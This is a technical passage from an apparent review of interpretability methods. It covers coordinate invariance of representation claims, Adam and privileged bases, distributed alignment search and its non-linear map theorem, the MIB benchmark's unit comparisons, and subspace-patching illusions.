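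They also trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. Both learned essentially as well as the ordinary model, and the kurtosis in their streams was almost exactly 3. In one, all layers used the same rotation, and the extreme values reappeared when they examined the activations in the axes the layers computed in. In the other, each layer had its own rotation, and only a small excess remained. The layers seem to produce the effect together when they share a set of axes.

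The most likely remaining cause was Adam, the optimizer that updates the weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by an estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. To compute this estimate, it squares the gradients entry by entry. Singh (2026) explains in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that squaring and then rotating gives a different result from rotating and then squaring. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't square the gradients, so rotating its starting weights only rotates the solution it reaches.

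Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a model with 12 million parameters on children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent, although gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The result is good evidence for this one small model, though they call it conclusive. *S2D* (2026) also cites related work in which making Adam less adaptive reduced the extreme values.

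Singh found a similar dependence inside attention heads. He started from copies of a transformer that computed the same function but had their queries and keys rotated together within each head. The copies stayed indistinguishable when trained with gradient descent, but with Adam they separated at the first step. That first separation was four orders of magnitude larger than the one between two runs whose starting weights differed by a tiny random amount. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. These products affect the output, so the change of coordinates had led to a different function.

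Large residual coordinates therefore consistently appear in models trained with Adam. But Elhage and colleagues' rotated models learned equally well without them in the residual stream, so an unusually large coordinate is at least as informative about the optimizer as about the task.

### Stating what a claim should survive

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, propose that researchers should state which coordinate changes a claim has to survive. Their main target is the hypothesis that networks represent concepts in linear form, for instance as directions in the space of activations. They argue that this is really a family of hypotheses, because researchers disagree, often without noticing, about when two representations count as the same. Their scheme has four parts, which the landmark example can illustrate:

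- The group is the set of coordinate changes that count as a new description of the same thing, such as all rotations.
- The object is whatever the researcher extracts from the activations, together with the rule by which it changes with the coordinates. Here it is a displacement, the step from the average activation for Colosseum prompts to the average for Eiffel Tower prompts.
- The procedure computes the object. In this case it subtracts one average from the other.
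- The predicate is the statement about the object, for example that adding the displacement raises the logit of Paris relative to that of Rome.

The claim has to meet two conditions. The first is internal. If φ is the representation, g a change from the group, F the procedure, m the object and P the predicate, then:

F(g·φ) = g·F(φ)  and  P(g·m) = P(m)

The first condition is that changing the coordinates before the calculation gives the same object as changing them afterwards, and that the statement about the object is equally true in both coordinate systems. The second is that the group of coordinate changes includes every change the architecture already permits at the place where the researcher reads the activations. Without the second condition, anyone could meet the first by choosing a group so small that it changes nothing.

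The landmark displacement meets the first condition even for affine changes, which combine an invertible matrix A with a shift t. The shift adds t to both averages, so it cancels when they are subtracted, and the displacement v becomes Av. Its effect on the logits stays the same once the later weights compensate. A different predicate, that the displacement is perpendicular to the one for the text's language, would hold after rotations but not after stretching.

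The second condition depends on where the researcher takes the measurement. Changing the query and key coordinates doesn't affect angles measured in the residual stream. For the queries and keys themselves, any invertible matrix can change the coordinates while the function stays fixed, so ordinary angles and lengths have no fixed value. Many current models encode word order by rotating pairs of query and key coordinates, which restricts the choice of matrix. But Yao and colleagues show that a researcher can still scale each pair by its own factor, which changes the cosines.

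This has consequences for a memory-saving method called KeyDiff, which discards stored keys on the basis of their cosine similarity to one another. Two sets of weights that compute the same function could lead it to discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues do not question how well KeyDiff works, only its geometric explanation. They suggest another measure of the distance between two keys:

d(k₁, k₂)² = (k₁ − k₂)ᵀ Ω (k₁ − k₂)

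Ω is the average of qqᵀ over the queries that occur in practice, and d² is the average squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. Any permitted change of coordinates leaves d² unchanged.

### Displacements, probes and what each measure needs

A linear probe is a set of coefficients w that estimates a property from an activation h by taking the inner product wᵀh. Probes and displacements have the same format in a computer, and researchers often use one as the other. But when the coordinates change by A, a displacement v becomes Av and a probe w becomes A⁻ᵀw.

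In the worked example, adding the readout (2, −1) to h = (3, 1) gives (5, 0). After stretching, the readout is (1, −2) and h is (6, 0.5), so adding them gives (7, −1.5). In the original coordinates that is (3.5, −3), not (5, 0). The output happens to be 10 in both cases, but any other part of the network would receive a different input. Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, no rule for turning probes into displacements respects every invertible change of coordinates, except the rule that turns every probe into a zero displacement.

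An inner product lets researchers use a probe as a displacement, but it restricts the coordinate changes they can allow. With the ordinary inner product, they can allow only isometries (rotations, reflections and shifts). If they care only about the displacement's direction, they can also allow similarities, which add uniform scaling. Yao and colleagues examine a method for making models more truthful that handles scale carefully by multiplying each probe direction by the standard deviation of the activations along it, so the size of the intervention scales with the activations.

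Their audit sorts common measures by the largest of these groups that leaves them unchanged:

| Largest group | Measures that survive |
|---|---|
| Affine maps | exact rank, span, dimension of the overlap between subspaces, canonical correlation |
| Similarities | cosines and angles, leading principal subspace, effective rank, nearest neighbours, linear CKA (a common score for comparing representations) |
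| Isometries | norms, distances, size of an intervention, reconstruction error |

At the final layer, the group of invertible affine maps is a natural limit on the coordinate changes to consider. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) derives, under standard assumptions that exclude degenerate cases, that two models with the same behaviour have final-layer representations related by such a map. Non-linear maps allow more freedom and raise separate problems.

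An analysis with several steps is usually unaffected by a change of coordinates only if every step is. For example, the comparison method SVCCA ends with canonical correlation, which is unaffected by any affine change of coordinates. But SVCCA first discards the directions with the least variance, and stretching the axes can change which directions those are.

Yao and colleagues find a similar shift in a study by Arditi and others, which concluded that a single direction controls whether language models refuse requests. The study computed a difference between average activations. Adding this difference to the activations used both its direction and its length, while removing the activations' component along it used only its direction. Both interventions worked, and the study presented them as evidence for the same refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept each result but argue that the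 joint conclusion is stronger than either result supports, because it treats a vector with a specific length and a direction alone as the same object.

This criticism is fairly mild, because every nonzero displacement has a direction and the two results are therefore closely related. The worked example shows a more specific difference between them. After stretching, adding v had the same effect as before, but removing the component along v did not. Both effects are well defined in a residual stream with RMSNorm, where the architecture permits no stretching. The same pair of experiments would be harder to defend on queries or keys.

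A more basic objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, and their geometry is a fact about the model people use, even if other weights would compute the same function. Yao and colleagues agree, but reply that this fact is about those weights and the training that produced them, so anyone who wants to generalize from it must show that it is stable across random seeds and training runs. The evidence on Adam supports them, since the outlying coordinates disappear when the model is trained with a different optimizer. A claim about particular weights may still be enough for someone who only wants to monitor or edit one finished model.

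### Choosing an inner product

Some researchers choose the inner product to suit the model. Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a causal inner product in 2024, under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely of one another, such as the language of a word and the gender it refers to. For two vectors u₁ and u₂ in the space of the unembedding matrix, which has one vector per token, the usual form is:

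⟨u₁, u₂⟩ = u₁ᵀ Σ⁻¹ u₂

Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. If the coordinates of the stream change by A, each unembedding vector u becomes A⁻ᵀu and Σ⁻¹ becomes AΣ⁻¹Aᵀ, so A cancels in the inner product uᵀΣ⁻¹v. Angles defined by this inner product therefore stay the same when the coordinates are stretched, unlike ordinary cosines. The calculation is equivalent to whitening the vectors, which makes their coordinates uncorrelated with equal variance, and then taking ordinary inner products.

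Surviving a change of coordinates does not make the result meaningful. Yao and colleagues report an objection from Golechha and others that near-orthogonality is common in high dimensions and that whitening can produce it. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically differs from 0 by only about 0.016. As an extreme example of whitening, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart but become exactly perpendicular if the sum of their own products uuᵀ replaces Σ. The same happens to any set of linearly independent vectors with as many members as dimensions, whatever the vectors represent. The effect is weaker in a real model because the vocabulary is much larger than the number of dimensions.

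Yao and colleagues conclude that the dispute is about which inner product justifies the claim of orthogonality. Naming the inner product makes that question precise, but answering it requires comparing separable concepts with unrelated or randomly chosen pairs of directions after the same whitening. If those pairs are just as close to perpendicular, the angle between two separable concepts is no evidence of how the model organizes them.

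### A measurement that changed with the coordinates

Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, tested how much these issues affect a complete measurement procedure, which uses a model's activations to estimate whether a retrieved text contains the evidence needed to answer a question. The procedure finds the main directions in which the activations for the text vary, then scores how much of the activations for the correct answer lies in those directions.

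It uses parallel analysis to decide how many directions to keep. The activations form a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. The method shuffles each column separately, which destroys the correlations between coordinates, and then computes the variance along the main directions of the shuffled table. It repeats this 50 times. It then goes through the main directions of the original table in order of decreasing variance, keeps each one whose variance exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled variances at the same rank, and stops at the first that does not.

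The weakness is that shuffling depends on the axes. Suppose all the variation in a large table lies along one direction, with a variance of 2. If that direction is the first axis, shuffling the first column leaves its variance at 2, so the real variance does not exceed the shuffled one and the method keeps nothing. If the direction lies at 45 degrees between two axes, each column has a variance of 1. The largest variance after shuffling is then only slightly above 1, which is less than the real variance of 2, so the method keeps one direction. Karasan also proves that no reference built only from the data can keep the exact distribution of every coordinate, rotate along with the data and still remove the correlations.

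He used four small RMSNorm models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-1.7B) and one LayerNorm model, Pythia-1B, with questions from three datasets. The texts came in pairs, one with the evidence and one without. He generated five rotations of the residual stream for each model, and those for Pythia all left the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged. The rotated models gave the same output tokens as the originals on his test prompts. He used the original models to set the threshold for deciding whether a text contained the evidence, then kept it fixed.

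Five models, three datasets and five rotations gave 75 comparisons of 100 texts each. The rotations left each model's behavior exactly the same, but in the median comparison, the number of retained directions changed for 79% of the texts, and the decision about the evidence changed for 26%. The changes in the number of directions were small. The median change was 2, and the original median was 39.

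Karasan ran two further checks on the RMSNorm models after seeing the main results. First, he repeated the random shuffling with new seeds and no rotation. None of 1,200 decisions changed, and only 74 of the counts did. Second, he left out the step that divides every coordinate by its standard deviation, which also depends on the axes, and only subtracted the averages. The variances along the main directions of the real data were then the same before and after rotation, apart from rounding, so only the shuffled reference could differ. The count still changed for 1,141 of 1,200 texts. The exact rates may not hold elsewhere, because all five models are small and he used only one rerun for the first check and one rotation per model for the second.

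He also tried two scores that use only inner products between activation vectors, which rotation does not change. Rotating the activations changed these scores by less than 10⁻⁷. On a standard measure of how well a score separates the two kinds of text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two scores had medians of 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for the original procedure. The model's probability for the correct answer, which requires no internal measurement, reached 0.689. Removing the dependence on coordinates therefore did not measurably worsen the separation in these tests, but none of the internal scores did much better than the output probability.

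## How flexible the mapping from network to algorithm may be

An alignment map between a network and an algorithm is also a change of coordinates. Karasan chose his rotations at random because they should have made no difference, but a researcher looking for an algorithm in a trained network searches for coordinates that separate the algorithm's variables and keeps the ones that work best. Allowing more kinds of map makes the search more likely to find agreement, whether or not the network works like the algorithm.

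### Distributed alignment search

The standard search method is distributed alignment search (DAS). *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced it to replace a brute-force search over groups of neurons. It has five steps:

1. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and how many coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables.
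2. An invertible map φ turns the layer's activation h into a new vector z = φ(h). One block of z belongs to each variable, and the rest belongs to none.
3. The researcher runs the network on a base and a source input, copies one variable's block from the source into the base, and applies φ⁻¹ to turn the result back into an activation. The later layers then compute as usual.
4. The algorithm undergoes the same swap, which gives a predicted output. Gradient descent adjusts φ to make the network more likely to give that output, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
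5. After many such swaps, the researcher measures interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps that played no part in the training.

According to *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), the unassigned part of z is meant to hold activity that does not affect the behaviour. In the original method, the researcher has to search for the right block size by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size together with the rotation, using a mask of numbers between 0 and 1. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this general strategy "what-then-where", because the researcher picks the algorithm first and then looks for it. This leaves open whether another algorithm would fit equally well.

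A small example shows why the map is needed. Suppose a network records whether each pair of shapes matches as Y1 and Y2, with 1 for True and −1 for False, but one neuron holds Y1 + Y2 and another holds Y1 − Y2. In the earlier swap, Y1 was True and Y2 False in the base, which gives the activation (0, 2). In the source, Y1 was False and Y2 True, which gives (0, −2). Copying Y2 into the base should change the output from False to True. But copying the first neuron changes nothing, and copying the second just reproduces the source, for which the output is also False. An orthogonal map solves the problem:

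z₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2,  z₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

Now z₁ depends only on Y1, and z₂ only on Y2. The base becomes (1.41, −1.41) and the source (−1.41, 1.41). Copying the source's z₂ into the base gives (1.41, 1.41), which φ⁻¹ maps to (2, 0). This is the ordinary activation for two matching pairs, so the output is True.

DAS trains only on the final output, and no step checks what the swapped block contains. The original experiments found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another, as "puppy" implies "dog"). But the part that seemed to represent entailment could be split into parts that represented the identities of the words, while the equality representation could not be split this way. Even with a simple map and a perfect score, a block may therefore hold the information needed to compute a variable instead of the variable itself.

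### A map that does the algorithm's work

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a circuit that matches the equality algorithm only under a more complicated map. The circuit computes two intermediate values: D1, which records whether the first pair matches, and D2, which is the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step. The output copies D2 and does not depend on D1.

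No part of this circuit holds Y2. However, a researcher can define Y2 as True whenever D1 and D2 are equal, and this always gives the right value. With 1 for True and −1 for False, the map and its inverse are:

Y1 = D1,  Y2 = D1 × D2

D1 = Y1,  D2 = Y1 × Y2

If the base has Y1 = 1 and Y2 = −1, then D2 is −1 and the output is False. Setting Y2 to 1 and translating back makes D2 equal to 1, so the output becomes True, as the algorithm predicts. Every other swap also works, so the IIA is 1. But the inverse map itself computes Y1 × Y2, the algorithm's last step, and writes the answer into D2, which the circuit then copies. Linear maps cannot multiply two activations, so a search limited to them could not find this alignment.

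### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a perfect alignment always exists if the map can be any invertible function. Their theorem covers every algorithm for a task and every network that meets five assumptions:

- The inputs are countable. This is true of text and digital images, but not of networks that accept arbitrary real numbers.
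- Different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer. ReLU can violate this by turning different negative numbers into zero. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy it, if one ignores rounding.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it without a tie. Language models with large vocabularies may be unable to produce some tokens, although the evidence suggests that this is rare in practice.
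- The network is large enough. Each of the algorithm's variables needs its own coordinate, in the right order across the layers, and each layer needs at least one coordinate to spare.
- The network already solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions about distinct activations and reachable outputs the strongest of the five, and accept that both can fail. The proof also relies on there being infinitely many possible activations, but a real computer rounds numbers and can represent only finitely many.

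The task with three shapes, which has 81 possible inputs, illustrates the proof. The proof assumes that each input produces a different activation at the chosen layer. The map gives each activation a code with two coordinates, one for Y2 and one spare, so that either coordinate alone identifies the input. A swap combines the source's Y2 coordinate with the base's spare coordinate. Of the 6,561 combinations, 6,480 mix two different inputs.

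No input produces a mixed code on its own, so φ⁻¹ can translate it into any activation that is not already in use. The code identifies both the base and the source, which together determine the algorithm's answer, so the map sends it to an unused activation from which the later layers produce that answer. Such an activation always exists, because if one activation leads to an output without a tie, every activation in a small region around it leads to the same output. That region contains uncountably many points, while a countable set of inputs allows only countably many swaps.

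The resulting map is a lookup table of the algorithm's outputs, and the later layers only need to be able to produce each one. Such a map would also be hard to detect by checking whether the swapped activations look normal, because it could place each of them arbitrarily close to an ordinary activation that produces the right output.

Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting because it requires complete information about the network and the swaps. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples.

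### What the maps achieve in practice

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map to find out how much of this happens in practice. With the identity map, they leave the neurons as they are and search for the best ones to swap. The second is the orthogonal map that DAS normally uses. The third is a reversible network, a stack of non-linear layers that can be undone exactly, which they make more flexible by adding depth or width.

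Their first network was a three-layer perceptron with 16 neurons per layer, trained on hierarchical equality. Each of the four objects was a list of four real numbers instead of a shape. The network answered more than 99% of the inputs correctly. They tested one algorithm that computes both equalities first, one that computes only the left equality first, and one that copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step.

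The identity map generally gave the lowest IIA. With orthogonal maps, the IIA for both equality algorithms fell substantially at the third layer, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the drop disappeared and the IIA was nearly perfect at every layer. The evidence that the network uses the equalities early on and has combined them by the third layer therefore depends on the kind of map.

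The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at around 50% with all three maps. Further tests suggested that the activations contained the object's identity but that the reversible network was too small to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard take Sutter and colleagues' experiments to show that such maps are strikingly difficult to learn. This is true for the copying algorithm, but the same kind of map worked almost perfectly for the other two, so researchers can't rely on that difficulty as a safeguard.

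In the best of five runs, the most flexible maps also reached an IIA above 80% at the first layer of an untrained perceptron with random weights. Simpler maps reached higher scores only as training progressed.

The second task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tried to align this algorithm with the middle layer of Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task.

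The reversible networks aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. They could also align it with the trained 31-million and 70-million-parameter models, which can't do the task, but the IIA was lower than before training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training, the activations of these small models concentrate in a few directions, which makes the information harder for the map to use.

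These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A network that fails the task can still score well on swaps, because when the base and source inputs differ, the map can send the mixed code to an activation that gives the algorithm's answer. When the base and source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so any error the network makes on that input remains.

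Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through its training. The model began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers eventually reached perfect IIA, while the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This seems to favour linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. However, the IIA of linear maps sometimes exceeded the model's accuracy, so these maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

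### Implementation and explanation

The theorem revives an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that almost every physical system carries out almost every computation if all that is required is a mapping from the system's states to the computation's states. Many philosophers replied that the mapping must also respect causes and counterfactuals. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that the new theorem applies even to mappings that respect both.

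One definition of implementation has two steps. A researcher first translates the network into a new set of variables without losing information, then groups these variables so that interventions on the groups match interventions on the algorithm. Under this definition, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which translations are allowed, for example only linear ones.

They are willing to accept a definition that admits every translation. If a map gives perfect agreement, a researcher can use it to work out how to change the network's activations to get any result the algorithm predicts, and this control is real even if the map is very complicated. They think a good explanation may still be missing.

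Researchers usually want an explanation that also covers inputs they haven't tested. Suppose a child sees two shapes and two faces, and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ, as opposed to only one pair matching. If she does this by comparing the items in each pair and then comparing the results, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as she can tell up from down. If we explain her answers with a lookup table for shapes and faces, we can't predict how she will do with arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore expect an alignment to generalize only if its variables are ones the network uses. They cite a study by Jing Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on variants of a task, such as asking whether a price lies between two numbers in Canadian dollars or in Turkish lira.

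On this reply, the theorem holds, but evidence for a mapping must come from new inputs. The reply is convincing for the maps in the proof, because they are lookup tables with no entries for inputs nobody considered. It is less decisive for learned maps, because Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps had high IIA on held-out swaps, even for untrained networks, so they had learned something more general than a list of answers.

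### The case for linear maps

Another reply is that transformers have a reason to represent variables linearly. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, observe that several parts of a transformer read the residual stream linearly, including the unembedding and the value matrices of attention heads. Suppose some feature f of a text, such as the country it is about, can be recovered from the activation h by a linear readout in every context c:

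wᵀh(c) = g(f(c))

Two contexts with the same value of f then give the same inner product with w, so their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude that everything relevant to the feature lies in the same subspace in every context.

The theorem assumes the feature can be read linearly, which is most of what a critic would dispute. It does not apply to a variable that later layers use only through an MLP's activation function. Saurez and colleagues also acknowledge that it may fail for features that work through non-linear gating, such as attention queries and keys.

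They tested the argument by training a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with a small MLP in place of the linear unembedding. The network reached about 95% accuracy on new examples, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. With some random seeds, the embeddings formed a circle and the probe succeeded, so a non-linear readout allows non-linear representations but does not require them. With an ordinary unembedding, the probe could hardly have failed, because the unembedding is itself a linear readout of the answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the middle layers, where researchers usually look for an algorithm's variables.

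Saurez and colleagues also used the activation of a word such as "France" to recognize descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", without training on labelled examples. In the best attention head of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this method matched 83% of descriptions to the correct one of five countries and 52% of sentences to the correct one of six emotions. They did not intervene on the model, so the results do not show that it uses this information.

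There is also direct evidence that some networks store variables non-linearly. Csordás and others trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols and found "onion" representations, in which a vector's direction identifies the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the position. If the same symbol appears twice, both positions are stored along the same line, so no linear map can separate them.

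Other examples are less clear. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues list this as a non-linear representation, while Geiger, Harding and Icard call the same kind of feature multi-dimensional but linear. An orthogonal map can isolate the plane that contains the circle and swap both coordinates at once, so this case does not require a non-linear alignment map. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires one. However, most researchers have searched only with linear maps, which weakens this as evidence that no such variable exists.

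### Restricting the map

The obvious remedy is to limit the map's complexity. With an orthogonal map, swapping one variable reduces to a simple formula:

h′ = h(base) + P(h(source) − h(base))

P projects onto the subspace assigned to the variable. The map can't calculate a product of two activations or store a separate answer for every pair of inputs, which rules out both the alignment for the circuit with D1 and D2 and the general construction in the proof.

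Linear maps still leave a lot of freedom in large networks. Specifying a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space requires k(d − k) independent numbers. For 8 dimensions out of 16 this is 64 numbers, but for 512 out of 1,024 it is 262,144. With few training examples, such a map can overfit too. Reported results should therefore include the size of the subspace.

The restriction on the mapping also has to suit the coordinate changes that preserve the network's function. If such a change rotates the residual stream, an orthogonal search can still find the same subspace, now rotated, with the same IIA, but a search over individual coordinates may give a different answer. Where the architecture also permits stretching, as it does for queries and keys, only a search over all invertible linear maps is guaranteed to be able to recover the transformed subspace with the same IIA.

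Any restriction on the map can make the search miss a mechanism. If a network stores position by magnitude, as Csordás's networks do, a low IIA with a linear map reflects the map's limits. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps to researchers who have reason to think the features in question are linear. Other researchers have to weigh accuracy against complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that. Researchers had the same debate about probes and never settled it, though one of several proposals was to penalize a probe by the length of its description. Reporting the IIA for several kinds of map at least shows how flexible the map must be for the network to match the algorithm.

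### Untrained networks and new inputs

Another remedy is to repeat the procedure on a network with the same architecture but random weights, keeping the algorithm, kind of map, block size and amount of training data the same. If the untrained network scores as well as the trained one, the score is no evidence that training produced the mechanism.

Suppose an IIA above 0.9 counts as a pass, and that networks with the mechanism pass 95% of the time. If untrained networks pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability of a real mechanism from 0.5 to only 0.51, compared with 0.90 if they pass 10% of the time. The untrained-network control is worth running even with linear maps, because earlier studies with DAS sometimes found scores above chance in random networks.

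A flexible map that fails on a network with random weights could still align a trained network with the wrong algorithm, because the trained network may solve the task differently. Trying algorithms that the researcher believes to be false is a better check for this. Untrained networks can also be easier to align than trained ones, as the Pythia models with 31 million and 70 million parameters were, so their score doesn't exactly measure what the map contributes. In 2024, Arora and others applied a related control to causal methods. This control measures how well a method can fit arbitrary labels, and thus how much it can memorize.

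In the main experiments on names, the flexible maps did well on held-out sentences. But when Sutter and colleagues tested the map on sentences with none of the names used in training, the IIA was low. The map had evidently learned something about particular names, whereas the algorithm's variable concerns only their order. A held-out set wouldn't show this if it contained the same names as the training set.

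A low score on new names does not prove that the model lacks the variable, because a map trained on a wider range of names might have found it. A high score rules out a list of memorized answers, but the map could still compute the algorithm itself by a general rule, as the product D1 × D2 does for every possible input. Only a limit on the map's complexity excludes that alignment, so the strongest evidence would be a simple map that keeps its IIA on new kinds of input in the trained network but not in an untrained one.

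## Choosing between neurons, subspaces and learned features as units

Distributed alignment search (DAS) describes a variable as a subspace of a layer's activations, but a researcher could also look for it in individual neurons, or in features that a second network has learned to extract. If the mechanism is real, setting the variable to a given value should have the same effect under each description, though the descriptions may differ in how many units hold the variable and what those units are called.

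### One variable in three kinds of unit

In the earlier network with two neurons, one neuron holds Y1 + Y2 and the other holds Y1 − Y2, with 1 for True and −1 for False. If Y1 is True and Y2 is False, the activation is (0, 2). Changing Y2 to True gives (2, 0), and this change has three descriptions:

- In neurons, the first value rises from 0 to 2 and the second falls from 2 to 0.
- In subspaces, the activation moves along the direction (1, −1) and stays where it is along (1, 1).
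- In learned features, a feature for "Y2 is False" switches off and a feature for "Y2 is True" switches on.

Learned features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of a feature on the current input. Strengths are never negative, and most are zero on any given input. In the example, the feature for True has the direction (1, −1) and the feature for False has (−1, 1).

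All three descriptions lead to the same activation, and so to the same output from the later layers, provided the researcher makes the whole change each time. Switching off "Y2 is False" and doing nothing else gives (1, 1), in which Y2 is neither True nor False. Changing only the first neuron gives (2, 2), which doubles Y1 and also leaves Y2 at zero. Comparing a change to one neuron with a change to one feature would therefore show a difference unrelated to the mechanism.

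The sum of a sparse autoencoder's features only approximates the activation, so replacing the activation with that sum may change the output before any swap is made. Adding the difference back to the sum avoids this.

### What the MIB benchmark found

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, compared these kinds of unit on several language models, using the same pairs of inputs and the same predictions for each. (Another part of the benchmark compares methods for finding circuits.)

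In one task, the model is given the question "A box is brown. What color is a box?" with four lettered choices. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base prompt has choices A to D and the right answer is D, while the source prompt has choices M to P and the right answer is N, in second place. Copying the position variable from the source into the base should give B, the second letter in the base, while copying the answer variable should give N. Units that carry both variables can't pass both tests.

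Mueller and colleagues tried five kinds of swap at each layer. One replaces the whole activation, and another replaces only a subspace learned by DAS. The other three use a learned mask to select from existing units: the activation's coordinates, its principal components (the directions in which it varies most) or the features of a publicly available SAE. They trained both the masks and the DAS subspace to make the effects of the swaps match the algorithm. They tested only on inputs that the model answers correctly without intervention.

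The table gives interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first three columns are for Gemma-2 2B, and the last is for Llama-3.1 8B.

| Units in the swap | Answer position, colour questions | Answer position, science questions | Continent of a city | Carried 1 in addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 77 (93) | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
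| Chosen coordinates | 63 (84) | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Chosen principal components | 52 (81) | 64 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Chosen SAE features | 51 (65) | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the highest average everywhere except in addition on Gemma-2, where Mueller and colleagues judge the results to be at chance. SAE features averaged 1 to 14 points lower than plain coordinates in all 16 combinations of task, model and variable that included both. At the best layer, SAE features were ahead in three of the 16, by one point each. SAE features had a higher average than principal components on the colour questions and, on both models, for every city attribute. Mueller and colleagues mention only the first of these exceptions when they write that SAE features did worse than everything but the whole activation, so their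 summary is too harsh.

MIB concludes that directions which don't follow the axes are generally better units than coordinates. Its scores support this, but DAS can choose any direction, while a mask can only accept or reject existing units. Some of DAS's advantage may therefore come from its freer search, which a control with an untrained network could estimate. MIB uses "neurons" to mean the coordinates of any hidden vector, which for most of these tasks is the residual stream. The score for coordinates therefore depends on the choice of axes, a weakness the DAS score doesn't share.

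For some variables, all kinds of unit give similar results. On the science questions, every kind reached an IIA of at least 89% for the answer variable at its best layer. For the carried 1, no kind of unit did well on either model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not have such a variable or may store it non-linearly.

The benchmark also compared whole attention heads with subspaces of those heads in GPT-2 Small. Four of the model's heads make it less likely to repeat a name, and they carry both the position and the identity of that name. Mueller and colleagues predicted the logit difference from these two variables and measured the squared error after swaps. When they assigned whole heads to each variable, the error was 2.45 for position and 2.82 for identity. With subspaces, it fell to 2.20 and 2.08, so subspaces separated the two variables better than whole heads did.

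Two kinds of unit can have similar scores and still disagree on individual swaps. If each matches the algorithm on 70% of swaps, both may match it on as few as 40%. Comparing their outputs swap by swap would test more directly whether they describe the same mechanism.

### The subspace-patching illusion

A subspace can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network does not normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden neurons:

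hidden state = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but never changes on real inputs. The third carries the input to the output.

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Patching the third neuron changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5. Patching along a direction v of length 1 is the one-dimensional case of the earlier subspace swap:

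h′ = h(base) + (v·h(source) − v·h(base)) v

For the direction (1, 1, 0), v is (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source has a component of 5/√2 along v and the base has 1/√2, so the patch adds (4/√2)v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden state becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as before.

Patching either of the two neurons in this direction alone does not produce this result. Patching the first gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and patching the second changes nothing because it is 0 for both inputs. Patching the combined direction works because the first neuron differs between the inputs and the second affects the output. This patch gives the right output for every pair of inputs, so IIA cannot distinguish this direction from the third neuron.

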